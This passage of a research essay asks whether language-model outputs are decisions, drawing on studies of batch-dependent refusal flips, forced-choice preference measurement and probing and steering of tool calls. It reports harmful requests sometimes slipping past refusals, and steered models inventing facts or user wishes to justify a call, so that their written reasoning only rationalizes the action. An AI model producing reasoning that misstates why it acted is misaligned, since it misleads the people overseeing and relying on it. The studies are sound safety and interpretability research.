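| Batch with $\varepsilon = +0.01$ | 0.03 | Mary |
| Batch with $\varepsilon = -0.03$ | −0.01 | John |
| Copying heads removed | about −2.98 | John |
| Opposing heads removed | about 3.00 | Mary |

The circuit explains why the output was one of the two names rather than "table", since the heads raise the scores of names in the sentence. It also explains why the two names had close scores, because two strong contributions, 3.00 and −2.98, nearly cancelled. But it doesn't explain why the first batch produced "Mary" and the second "John", because those contributions were the same in both batches and only the rounding error differed.

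A researcher who looked only at the first batch could easily miss this. Removing the copying heads changes the answer from "Mary" to "John" by a wide margin, so they look like the reason "Mary" won. They were necessary, and on Hitchcock's view they may even be part of the explanation of why the output was "Mary" rather than "John", since "John" would almost certainly have won without them. But the opposing heads favored "John" nearly as strongly. Together, the two groups leave the odds between the names at 50.5 to 49.5, which explains "Mary" hardly better than it explains "John".

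Measuring the contributions more carefully would not help much. The margin is less than 1% of either contribution, so a 1% error in one of them could reverse the predicted winner. Storing 2.98 in bfloat16 rounds it to about 2.984, which alone removes more than a fifth of the margin.

Rounding is not chance in the sense that concerned Lewis, because the batch determines the error. The output therefore has a complete contrastive explanation, which is that the server grouped its sums in one way rather than another. But this explanation has nothing to do with what the sentence says about Mary, John or the drink. Elzein (2018), in *The demand for contrastive explanations*, argues that for many human choices we could not give a relevant contrastive explanation even if the choices were fully determined, and the same seems true of this output.

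### When "the model preferred A" is false

Interpretability researchers often say that a model "preferred" the token with the higher logit. This shorthand is harmless when the margin is far larger than the rounding noise, but it is false if rounding caused the model to output the token that would have had the lower logit in exact arithmetic.

In the sentence with a margin of 0.02, "Mary" had the higher exact score. But "the model preferred Mary" suggests that the result would hold up if the prompt were run again, and it would not. A more accurate summary is that the model scored both names well above other words and almost equal to each other, and produced "Mary" in this run. Rounding noise could change which name it produced, but would not make it produce something other than a name.

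An average can mislead in the same way. GPT-2 small preferred the right name by an average of 3.56 logits across a large set of sentences, but it had no such preference in a sentence where the two names had equal logits. A preference for one token is also not always a preference for one answer, so researchers would have to check this by generating many continuations.

Not every surprising answer is due to rounding noise. If GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a logit one higher than the right name's, it prefers the wrong name in the ordinary technical sense, even if the accepted circuit would have chosen the right one. Telling such an answer from one caused by noise requires knowing the margin and how much the logits change when the same prompt runs in a different batch. Circuit studies seldom report either for individual prompts.

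## Refusals that change with the batch

When a chatbot refuses to help with a burglary, people readily say that it decided not to. Refusal seems a better candidate for a decision than the choice between "Queens" and "New York City", because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and because refusing and complying have very different consequences. But a model also generates a refusal token by token. If "I" (as in "I can't help with that") and "Sure" have nearly equal logits, rounding noise can determine whether the user gets a refusal or an answer.

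### Harmful requests in batches of 1 to 32

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often this happens. The first experiment used three small chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 3 billion weights each. Each model answered the same prompts under greedy decoding, first alone and then in batches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. A program labeled every answer, and a flip was counted when a prompt's label in a batch differed from its label when run alone.

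The prompts included ordinary exam questions as well as safety tests. Batches change all kinds of answers, so a flipped refusal points to a special weakness in safety training only if safety labels flip more often than exam labels do. At first they seemed to, with safety labels flipping in 0.51% of comparisons and exam labels in 0.14%. A smaller repeat gave 1.68% and 0.42%, but its 187 prompts included some that had flipped in the first run. This explains the higher rates and makes the repeat weak independent confirmation.

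Kadadekar then reran 55 of the recorded flips on a different type of GPU. On a standard server, 22 of the labels changed again. With batch-invariant kernels, which fix the order of addition, no label changed, and every output was the same whether the prompt ran alone or in a batch. So rounding noise caused these flips. However, only 4 of the 22 came from prompts that test refusal, according to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum* (2026). The other 18 came from questions about social bias and common misconceptions, which the project also counts as safety.

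### What the scoring program counted

A reviewer read 63 of the apparent flips and judged 17 to be genuine. The other 46 were scoring program errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a flip. Kadadekar estimates that the true flip rate on the full set of prompts is about 0.16%, but cautions that only one person did the review.

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), the longer report behind the experiment, describes one such mistake. The program looked for phrases like "I can't" with a straight apostrophe. On one prompt, one model wrote a curly apostrophe, so the program recorded its refusal as compliance. That prompt produced five false flips.

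Small scoring errors matter a great deal here because changing the batch alters the wording of answers much more often than their outcome. Suppose 8% of answers change in wording, which is typical of these models, and the scoring program misclassifies one in twenty of those. These errors alone would produce a flip rate of 0.4%, close to the 0.51% in the first experiment. Errors are also more likely when scoring refusals, because finding a refusal in free text is harder than reading the letter of a multiple-choice answer. A poor scorer could therefore make safety look more fragile than capability even if both were equally stable.

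The corrected rate of 0.16% is almost the same as the 0.14% for capability labels. Kadadekar gives no hand-checked rate for capability, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it leaves little evidence of a difference. The results by task weaken that evidence further. The table shows the smaller repeat, with counts calculated from the technical report's percentages.

| Task | What it tests | Comparisons | Flips |
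|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | 390 | 0 |
| Jailbreak prompts | Refusing disguised harmful requests | 435 | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 390 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 390 | 12 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 600 | 5 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 600 | 0 |

The two refusal tasks had 5 flips in 825 comparisons, or 0.6%, against 0.4% for the two capability tasks. With only five flips in each pair of tasks, this difference is not meaningful. The fourfold gap between safety and capability came from BBQ and TruthfulQA. The technical report counts TruthfulQA as a safety task, but the appendix of Kadadekar's paper lists it under capability. Counting it as capability changes the rates to 1.2% for safety and 1.1% for capability.

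Answer length may explain some of what remains. Safety prompts took about three to five times as long to answer as capability prompts, presumably because the answers were longer. Longer answers would have more chances for a near-tie.

A larger test of 15 models, Banterhearts' *Technical Report 141* (2026), found no overall gap between safety and capability. Safety labels flipped in 0.75% of comparisons and capability labels in 0.80%. The safety rate ranged from zero in a small TinyLlama chat model to 2.39% in Microsoft's phi-2. Flips towards refusal outnumbered flips towards compliance by 159 to 81, whereas 26 of the 44 flips in the first experiment had weakened safety. The models whose wording changed most often also had the most safety flips. These results suggest that refusals flip for the same reason that other text changes, and that rounding does not generally weaken them.

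*Exact on Paper* (2026) reports similar flip rates for ordinary tasks. Restarting a server and rerunning the same requests changed 24.56% of texts but only 1.38% of graded outcomes.

### Twenty answers to each request

Experiments that use random sampling have produced much higher figures for unstable refusals. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 32% of the requests, Llama 3.1 8B's 20 answers did not all receive the same label.

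That 32% is the share of requests whose label changed at least once in 20 answers, while Kadadekar's 0.51% is a share of single comparisons. The way of counting makes a large difference. A model with a 95% chance of refusing a request on each attempt has a 64% chance of failing to refuse at least once in 20 attempts, since $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. If the chance of refusing is 99%, the chance of at least one failure is still 18%.

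The two figures also measure different kinds of noise. Under sampling, a model can refuse a request in one run and answer it in another because it gives some probability to each, whereas any change in the text under greedy decoding has to come from rounding. Larsen's results at temperature 0 are therefore the most comparable to the batch experiment. Across the five greedy runs, between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests changed label, depending on the model. At temperature 1, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%.

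The greedy figures also include a third source of variation, the judge. Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku to compare the four models and left it at its default temperature of 1, so sampling noise could change its verdict on the same text. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy answers to 154 of the requests, and the judge labelled those identical answers inconsistently for 9 requests, or 5.8%. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the rest, its inconsistency would account for about 51 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0. This is a rough extrapolation, and for Llama the same check found only 1 inconsistent case in 643.

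*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated greedy runs, the verdict of a judge at temperature 0 changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. The changes nearly cancelled out in the overall scores, so a benchmark average can stay almost the same while individual users get different replies.

### Judges that disagree

The 32% also depends on the judge, which was Llama 3.1 70B. With Claude as the judge, the figure for the same model was 27.3%, and the figures for all four models ranged from 18.4% to 27.7%. On the two models that both judges labelled, they agreed on 89.1% of answers. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. When they disagreed, Claude was stricter about 81% of the time. The imbalance was greatest over what counts as a refusal. Claude found partial or full compliance in 2,520 answers that Llama had labelled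 as refusals, while the reverse happened only 203 times.

Larsen also counted only the answers on which both judges agreed, and the share of requests that changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of the remaining instability is surely real, but the lower figure doesn't measure it accurately. Judges tend to disagree on borderline answers, so removing those answers also removes many of the cases where the model's answers were inconsistent.

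The same problem affects refusals of harmless requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers repeated harmless requests that models had refused once. For one model, the estimated share of refusals that could turn into compliance ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending on how the researchers counted answers that two judges disagreed on.

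### Refused in 52% of batches

Suppose that, under greedy decoding, a model refuses a request for burglary instructions in 99.9% of batches and a request for a page of a recent novel in 52%. Larsen found requests whose answers were split nearly as evenly as in the second case. Of the 20 answers to one request for a copyrighted passage, 10 were refusals, 7 were partial answers and 3 were full answers. All 15 requests about self-harm had at least 16 of their 20 answers under a single label, but only 11% of the 112 requests related to copyright did.

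One view is that every refusal is equally the model's decision. The same weights processed the request and produced the reply, and a court that rules five to four has decided as fully as one that rules unanimously. As with the recommendation of a flat, a refusal of the novel request may also be stable once the model has written "I can't".

But in a close court ruling, the deciding judge still votes on the arguments, whereas the server's batch size determined whether the model provided the page of the novel. Reasons on both sides, such as the author's copyright and the reader's interest, may explain why refusal and compliance were nearly tied, but not why this user got a refusal and the next one got the page.

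The percentages are also less informative than they look, because they depend on the server's traffic, as the odds of 992 to 8 in the Feynman experiment do. The model must reach at least one near-tie on the burglary request too, since it would otherwise refuse in every batch, and the margin there might be as narrow as the one in the novel case.

Stability across batches is also weak evidence of stability under other trivial changes. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), changing the batch size altered 0.52% of answers to BBQ questions, while swapping the order of the answer options altered 38% to 73% in the same base models. A refusal that holds in every batch but disappears when the user adds "please" would hardly count as a decision either.

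So the two refusals are alike only in that some token had the highest logit each time. If the model also refuses the burglary request in other wordings, the refusal fits a disposition, and a rare answer that gets through is like the pharmacist's tremor. A single refusal of the novel request doesn't show a disposition to refuse it. The model treated that request as borderline, and the batch determined whether it refused.

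We don't know whether the two refusals have the same internal cause, partly because researchers tend to leave out prompts that a model refuses about half the time. To find how models represent refusal, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) collected 25 answers to each of 1,946 prompts and discarded every prompt for which fewer than 80% of the answers had the same clear result. This rule would have excluded the novel request.

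### The model, the developer or the operator

If a server received a million requests a day for help with burglary and refused 99.9% of them, it would still answer a thousand. Someone might reasonably ask who is responsible for those answers.

We usually hold someone responsible only if they could have noticed the problem and acted differently. The model has no information about the batch, and greedy decoding picks the highest-scoring token even when another score is close. The case for blaming the model is that flipped requests differ from others mostly in their narrow margins, which come from the weights. But this explains the flip in the way a weak beam explains a bridge collapse, for which we still hold the engineers responsible.

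The developer's position is closer to the engineers'. Developers choose the examples that teach a model what to refuse, and they can look for narrow margins before release by running each test prompt several times in different batches. They could also widen the margins, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did for mathematics problems, although that could make the model give a wrong answer to a harmful request more consistently. In the developer's defence, a model that refuses some requests and answers others will have difficult cases in between, and either reply is acceptable for some of them. A developer who publishes the weights also cannot test every server that will run them.

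The operator controls that server and can switch on batch invariance, a setting described in vLLM's *batch invariance*. Banterhearts reports that this reduces throughput by about 34%, which it considers too much for most applications. An operator who knows about the flips and leaves the setting off has accepted them in exchange for speed. The project's report on the kernel test treats the model, scheduler and kernels as a single unit for safety testing, which also gives the operator much of the responsibility.

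But a repeatable reply can still be wrong. If every request went through one fixed order of arithmetic, the model would either always or never refuse the novel request. If it never refused, the operator would have removed the inconsistency but given the page to everyone instead of to 48% of users.

The other users in the batch are the least responsible for these changes. Kadadekar found no overall effect from the content of neighbouring requests, but the test could not have detected a difference smaller than 4.7 percentage points.

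It seems fairest to hold the developer responsible for how close the model comes to answering a clearly harmful request, and the operator for giving two people different replies to the same request. The burglary answers are mainly the developer's fault, because the choice of kernel would not have mattered if the margins had been wide. With the novel, where either reply might be defensible, the main complaint is unequal treatment, which the operator could have prevented. Many commercial chatbots come from companies that both train the model and run the servers, and those companies are responsible for both problems.

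## Forced choices used to measure a model's preferences

One borderline refusal is weak evidence of a model's dispositions, but many choices together may form a pattern. To measure preferences, researchers show a model hundreds or thousands of pairs of options and look for a ranking that would explain its answers. Most of their prompts allow only "A" or "B" as an answer, so the model must pick one even if it has no preference. Its answer to the same question often changes from run to run. This may be evidence that the model has no preferences, depending on which answers change.

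### Preferences with noise

Economists and psychologists describe variable choices with *random utility* models. Each option has a *utility*, a number for how much the chooser values it, and noise shifts the comparison a little each time. In the logistic version, the probability of taking A over B is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)/s}}$$

where $s$ is the size of the noise. If the two utilities are equal, the chooser takes A 50% of the time. A gap of $0.1s$ raises this to 52.5%, and a gap of $3s$ to 95.3%.

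Someone who always values A slightly more, by $0.1s$, will therefore still take B in 47.5% of trials. Her preference stays the same throughout, so frequent flips are expected from a stable preference when the gap is near zero. Frequent flips at a gap of $3s$ would be evidence against a stable preference, although even at that gap she would take B at least once in 38% of ten-trial runs. Small gaps are also hard to detect. The difference between 52.5% and 50% reaches two standard errors only after about 1,600 trials, and many studies use only ten trials per question.

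With only two possible tokens, the softmax function from the first section gives exactly this formula, with logits as utilities and temperature as $s$. A single pair can't test the formula, because any model that samples between "A" and "B" will fit it. Testing it requires using the same utilities for many pairs. If A's utility is $3s$ higher than B's, and B's is $0.1s$ higher than C's, the model should choose A over C 95.7% of the time.

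### Drugs with four ratings

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether a model's choices follow from the facts it reads. They asked four models from the GPT-5, Qwen and Ministral families to choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. In the drug problems, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the goal was the best five-year outcome for patients. Other problems concerned public policies and software. Each option beat the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model had to name an option and the attribute that mattered most.

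The researchers used 400 problems for fitting and kept 100 for testing. Each appeared in four layouts, with two orders of the attributes and both assignments of the labels A and B, and the model answered each layout three times. For each theme and model setting, they then fitted

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

$d_f$ is A's lead over B on attribute $f$, from −2 to 2, and $\beta_f$ is the weight of that attribute. This is the random utility formula with utilities built from the ratings, plus a term $\beta_0$ for any general tendency to choose the letter "A".

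Suppose the weight on efficacy is 1.2, the weight on safety is 0.9, and the lean towards "A" is 0.1. One drug is a step more effective, the other is a step safer, and they are otherwise equal. If the more effective drug is A, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.4, and the model chooses that drug 60% of the time. If it is B, the model chooses it 55% of the time. The percentages differ only because the lean towards "A" adds to the preference for the more effective drug in the first layout and subtracts from it in the second.

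The fitted models predicted 80.4% of individual answers to the held-out problems. A rule that weighted all four attributes equally predicted 69.2%, and one that picked the option that was better on more attributes predicted 63.4%. The fitted models' remaining errors were largely unavoidable, because two answers to the same problem, across layouts and repeats, agreed only 73.3% of the time. At that rate, always predicting the more common answer to each problem would match at most about 84% of individual answers.

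The stated reasons matched less well, with the models naming the attribute that contributed most to the fitted prediction 61.0% of the time. Some of the mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally. The named attribute differed from the top contributor 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

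Other mismatches were more serious. Freedman and Toni tested 314 cases in which the named and fitted attributes differed. Removing the fitted attribute from the prompt changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. Still, the models did not name attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border, the models called that attribute the most important in at most 0.3% of answers.

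### From pet parrots to human lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the method to a much wider range of options. They wrote 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They usually put each prompt to the model ten times at temperature 1, in both orders, and pooled the answers. Their version of random utility draws each option's utility from a bell curve with its own mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$:

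$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic curve. The prompt doesn't include a tie as an option, so a pooled result near 50% is interpreted as indifference.

A single set of utilities predicted a model's choices better the larger the model was. Cycles, in which a model chooses $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$, fell below 1% in the largest models. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

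In the most widely discussed result, Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They calculated such exchange rates by fitting $U(N) = a\ln N + b$ to the utility of saving $N$ lives in each country. A ten-to-one rate can come from a strong preference between countries or from a weak response to the number of lives. If $a$ is $0.1s$ for both countries, a difference in $b$ of only $0.23s$ produces a ten-to-one rate, but the model would choose the favoured country just 56% of the time when the number of lives is equal. If $a$ is $s$, the same rate implies that the model would choose that country 91% of the time.

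In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison but let GPT-4o answer that it was indifferent. GPT-4o then treated lives in different countries as equal. Forced choice may therefore have made a trivial preference look like a ranking of lives by country. But the neutral answer is not obviously more accurate, because chatbots learn in training to say that all lives matter equally. The preference could also still influence choices when no neutral answer is available.

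In their survey experiments, Khan and colleagues also reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. The researchers ran each query three times at temperature 0, where almost any difference between runs comes from rounding noise.

Later studies handle order and repetition differently. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) randomizes the order of moral options, which cancels position bias over many questions, but a single answer may still depend on the order. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) asks about all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, ten times each. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) lets some models reason before giving a letter. A near-tie early in that reasoning could lead two runs to opposite answers, even if each run ended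 with a wide margin between "A" and "B".

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also uses paired choices to measure their preferences, in case those preferences deserve respect. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a 50-round tournament in which the model chose between realistic tasks, and the results gave each of 3,640 tasks an Elo rating. On the usual chess scale, Elo ratings use the logistic formula with $s$ at about 174 points. If every task appeared once per round, the tournament compared at most 1.4% of the possible pairs. Most pairs of closely rated tasks would then never have been compared directly, and their order would depend on results against other tasks.

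In a second test, the model chose between being helpful and a change meant to improve its own welfare, such as being told about its harmful mistakes. Mythos 5.1 chose the welfare change in 25% of trades, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 5. The 25% figure would suggest firm preferences if the model always took the change in a quarter of the trades, but a good deal of noise if it took the change a quarter of the time in every trade. Anthropic cautions that its welfare results may also reflect the model's tone, character or awareness of being tested.

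### What a 50% result can mean

When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar pattern, but with "B". The researchers conclude that models have learned to express indifference by repeating one letter. Their evidence is that the fitted utilities predicted other choices better when the two orders were pooled, which counts such cases as 50% for each option.

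This is good evidence that the two utilities were close. It doesn't show that the repeated letter expresses indifference, since a bias towards the first option could produce the same answers. Suppose the first position is worth an extra $5s$, and the model values the car more than the money by $s$. It takes the car 99.8% of the time when the car comes first and 1.8% when it comes second. The average is 51%, but without the bias the model would take the car 73% of the time. Averaging the two log-odds, 6 and −4, recovers the correct gap of 1. With ten answers per order, though, the researchers would probably see 10 out of 10 and 0 out of 10, which are too extreme to give usable log-odds, so they would need the logits.

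Greedy decoding can also produce "A" in both orders without any learned bias, if the two logits round to the same number and the software breaks ties by choosing "A".

Swapping the order of the options shows whether a model has a position bias or is evenly split, but not whether an even split reflects indifference or a missing preference. To test that, researchers can improve one option, as with the dollar added to a can of soup or a salary. If choices are noisy, the improvement must be large enough that the model reliably picks the new version over the old one.

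| Reason for a 50% average | How often the model takes $x$, listed first and second | After an improvement to $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 50% and 50% | $x$ beats $y$ reliably |
| No ranking of $x$ and $y$ | 50% and 50% | Still about 50% |
| Close utilities and a position bias | Near 100% and near 0% | $x$ wins in both orders if the improvement outweighs the bias |
| Position alone | Near 100% and near 0% | The same letter as before |

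Suppose a model chooses $3,500 over $3,000 in 95% of trials, and chooses $3,000 and the car equally often in both orders. If it is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose $3,500 over the car about 95% of the time. If it chooses $3,500 and the car equally often too, no single scale of value fits all three results. A model that doesn't rank the money against the car might instead choose the same letter whichever option it labels. The order test would then make it look biased, but unlike a model that responded only to position, it would still choose $3,500 over $3,000 in both orders.

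Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, describe the same pattern in general form. A person chooses $x$ over $y$ half the time and $x$ over $z$ half the time, but always chooses $y$ over $z$. Indifference cannot explain this, because someone indifferent between $x$ and each of the others would also be indifferent between $y$ and $z$. They think she probably cannot compare $x$ with $y$ or $z$. They also warn that passing their formal test for indifference proves little, because someone who chooses $x$ over $y$ 99% of the time passes it, but more likely prefers $x$ and occasionally makes a mistake.

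Researchers can also let models give a neutral answer. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when asked to state their preferences, and they gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends", which fits a missing preference or missing information better than indifference. The researchers excluded the neutral answers because they needed complete rankings, so those rankings leave out the cases closest to a tie.

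### Pattern and occasion

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to credit something with beliefs and desires when doing so reliably predicts its behaviour, an approach he called the *intentional stance*. A chess computer's opponent can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and sees the threats on the board, without knowing how its circuits work. For Dennett, there is no further fact about whether the computer really has those beliefs and desires. Freedman and Toni draw on a related view, Eric Schwitzgebel's *superficialism*, which holds that belief depends on stable patterns of behaviour and related dispositions rather than on what a system is made of. They claim only a weak form of belief for their models, limited to simple choices like the ones they tested.

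On this view, a choice is the model's own if it belongs to a pattern that predicts the model's behaviour. If a model regularly favours effective drugs, then in this sense it has made a decision when it picks the more effective one, even if it gives the wrong reason.

It is less clear whether this pattern belongs to the model itself. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model may be answering as a character would. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various politicians, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The same weights can therefore produce many sets of preferences. Under the intentional stance, we can still attribute preferences to the model under a particular prompt. Anthropic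 likewise limits its welfare assessment to the Claude assistant character.

A harder objection is that a pattern can exist without a decision. Elo ratings predict the results of chess games with the same formula that predicts a model's choices, but nobody chooses the winner. Even if a system does choose, a pattern across thousands of its answers may not show how it produced any one of them. A model might answer a drug question by repeating a memorized phrase, and the answer could still match the prediction.

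The reply is that we credit people with decisions on the same basis, as with the person who returns a wallet without thinking it over. Besides checking the match, we can change the efficacy ratings in that prompt, as with the number of bricks in the riddle, and see whether the answer changes. In Freedman and Toni's tests on GPT-5-mini, removing attributes with larger weights changed more of its choices than removing those with smaller weights, as we would expect if the reply is right.

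I find this convincing when the utility gap is wide. At a gap of $0.1s$, the pattern predicts that the model will choose A 52.5% of the time, so an answer of "B" fits that pattern almost as well as "A". As with the soup cans, the model's preferences may explain why it rejected a much worse third option, but not why it chose B over A, because the random draw at temperature 1 determined that choice.

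## Tool calls that can be predicted before the reasoning starts

Developers can give a language model *tools*, which are outside programs such as a search engine, a calculator or an email service. The prompt describes the tools, and the model calls one by writing a request in a fixed format. A reasoning model often writes hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it calls a tool or answers directly. If researchers can predict the call from the model's activations before the reasoning begins, the model may already have been committed to it, rather than deciding during the reasoning.

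### Reading an action from activations

To make such predictions, researchers use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. They record the activations $x$ for many prompts, note which runs ended in a tool call, and fit a list of weights $w$, one for each activation. For a new prompt, the probe gives the probability of a call as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}$$

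and predicts a call if $p$ is at least 0.5. The probe is separate from the model and doesn't affect what the model does.

Researchers usually report a probe's success as an *AUC* (or AUROC), the chance that a randomly selected run with a tool call scores higher than a randomly selected run without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two runs with calls score 0.9 and 0.6, and two without score 0.7 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Because only the order matters, the AUC would be 1 if every run with a call scored 0.51 and every other run scored 0.49, even though all the scores would be close to the threshold.

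Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, fitted probes to two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two sets of prompts. In When2Call, the right action may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or admit that the available tools can't help. The other set, from the benchmark BFCL, mixes simple requests that a tool can handle with requests that none of the tools can handle.

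Before the first token of reasoning, the best probe's AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The AUC fell when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning, but was close to 1 by the end. The early probe and the probe at the end of the reasoning predicted the same action more than 80% of the time.

A probe can also succeed by picking up what the prompt is about. Some When2Call prompts list no tools at all, so anyone reading them could predict that no call would follow. Esakkiraja and colleagues do not compare their probes with a classifier that sees only the text. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, made that comparison for Qwen3-8B, which had to follow a group conversation and either speak or stay silent. They found almost no early signal beyond the text when the model could reason first. Their probe had an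 AUC of 0.664 before the reasoning, against 0.631 from the text alone, and reached 0.976 after it. When they fine-tuned the model to act immediately without reasoning, the early signal was strong, with an AUC of 0.997 before the action, against 0.621 from the text.

### Pushing the model towards a call

To test whether the early signal affects the action, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models. They averaged the activations just before the reasoning over runs that ended in a call ($\mu_+$) and runs that did not ($\mu_-$), and added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream $h$:

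$$h' = h + \alpha(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ would move the average no-call state exactly onto the average call state. The researchers used strengths of 4, 8 and 12, and up to 30 for GLM on BFCL, where activations were much larger. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the state away from a call. The table gives the share of actions that flipped at the strongest setting, with 100 new prompts in each direction.

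| Model and benchmark | Strength | Calls removed | Calls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 12 | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 12 | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 12 | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 30 | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%, although the lowest rate in these results is 11%. As a control, the researchers steered with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task whose activations were of similar size. No action flipped, so the effect depended on the steering direction.

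It is less clear that the state before the reasoning caused the action. The researchers applied the push while the model read the prompt and again as it wrote each token, so the push could have changed the action by changing the reasoning. When Qwen answered without reasoning, the same pushes flipped 18% to 29% of actions, fewer than with reasoning. This might suggest that the early state had not already fixed the action, but the comparison is inconclusive because reasoning also gives the push hundreds more tokens to act on.

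### Reasons that fit the new action

Steering changed the written reasoning along with the action. In one example, a user asked to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen wrote that it could not play music. When steered towards a call, it noted that the tool only adjusted the volume, then set the volume to 100 anyway. In another example, Qwen was steered away from a call to search for a hair salon in "Pleasanton". Its reasoning questioned whether the search needed a state name and ran almost three times as long as it did without steering. Qwen then asked the user for more details.

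Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered answers. For Qwen on When2Call, they gave the same classification to 58 of the calls that steering added. In 53 of these, the steered model invented facts, default values or user wishes to justify the call. In the other 5, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. When steering removed a call, the answer more often included long hedging.

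Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that written reasoning often rationalizes the flipped action. Their examples support this for steered runs, but an ordinary run has no outside intervention to rationalize. Mendi and Bent tested a model with either the first half of its own reasoning or neutral filler of the same length. Its actions were closer to those it took with full reasoning when it had the first half. The effect was modest but statistically reliable, so the content of the reasoning had some influence on the action.

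### Early answers in GPT-OSS 20B

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for early commitment to answers rather than to tool calls. They tested five Gemma and Qwen models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and a probe read the activations at the colon.

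The probe's AUC was at least 0.988 for anachronisms and for questions about acceptable behaviour, and between 0.81 and 0.96 for sports. The probe was weakest on logic puzzles, where its AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88. Written reasoning also helped the models most on those puzzles, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than steering equally far in random directions perpendicular to it. Random steering also had some effect, and at high strengths it tended to flip about half the answers, as expected if the model were then guessing between two options.

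The results were different for GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The early probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, where its AUC was above 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect compared with random pushes, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains such models to use their written reasoning, so most of the computation that determines the answer happens there. If so, an early state could still predict the answer to an anachronism question, but the answer would depend more on the reasoning that followed.

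This hypothesis can't apply equally to all reasoning models, because steering changed the tool calls of two of them, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The steering method may also have failed. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because they thought this design needed a different technique.

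Yet Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) succeeded with simple addition in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*. Steering at strength −2 stopped GPT-OSS 20B from calling tools, and steering at +2 made it attempt a call on every question, though some of those calls named invalid tools. Chen and colleagues bypassed the reasoning in some of their tests, which would remove the step that Cox and colleagues think settles the answer. The disagreement could therefore come from the task, the steering method or whether the model reasoned first.

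### Three requirements for a commitment

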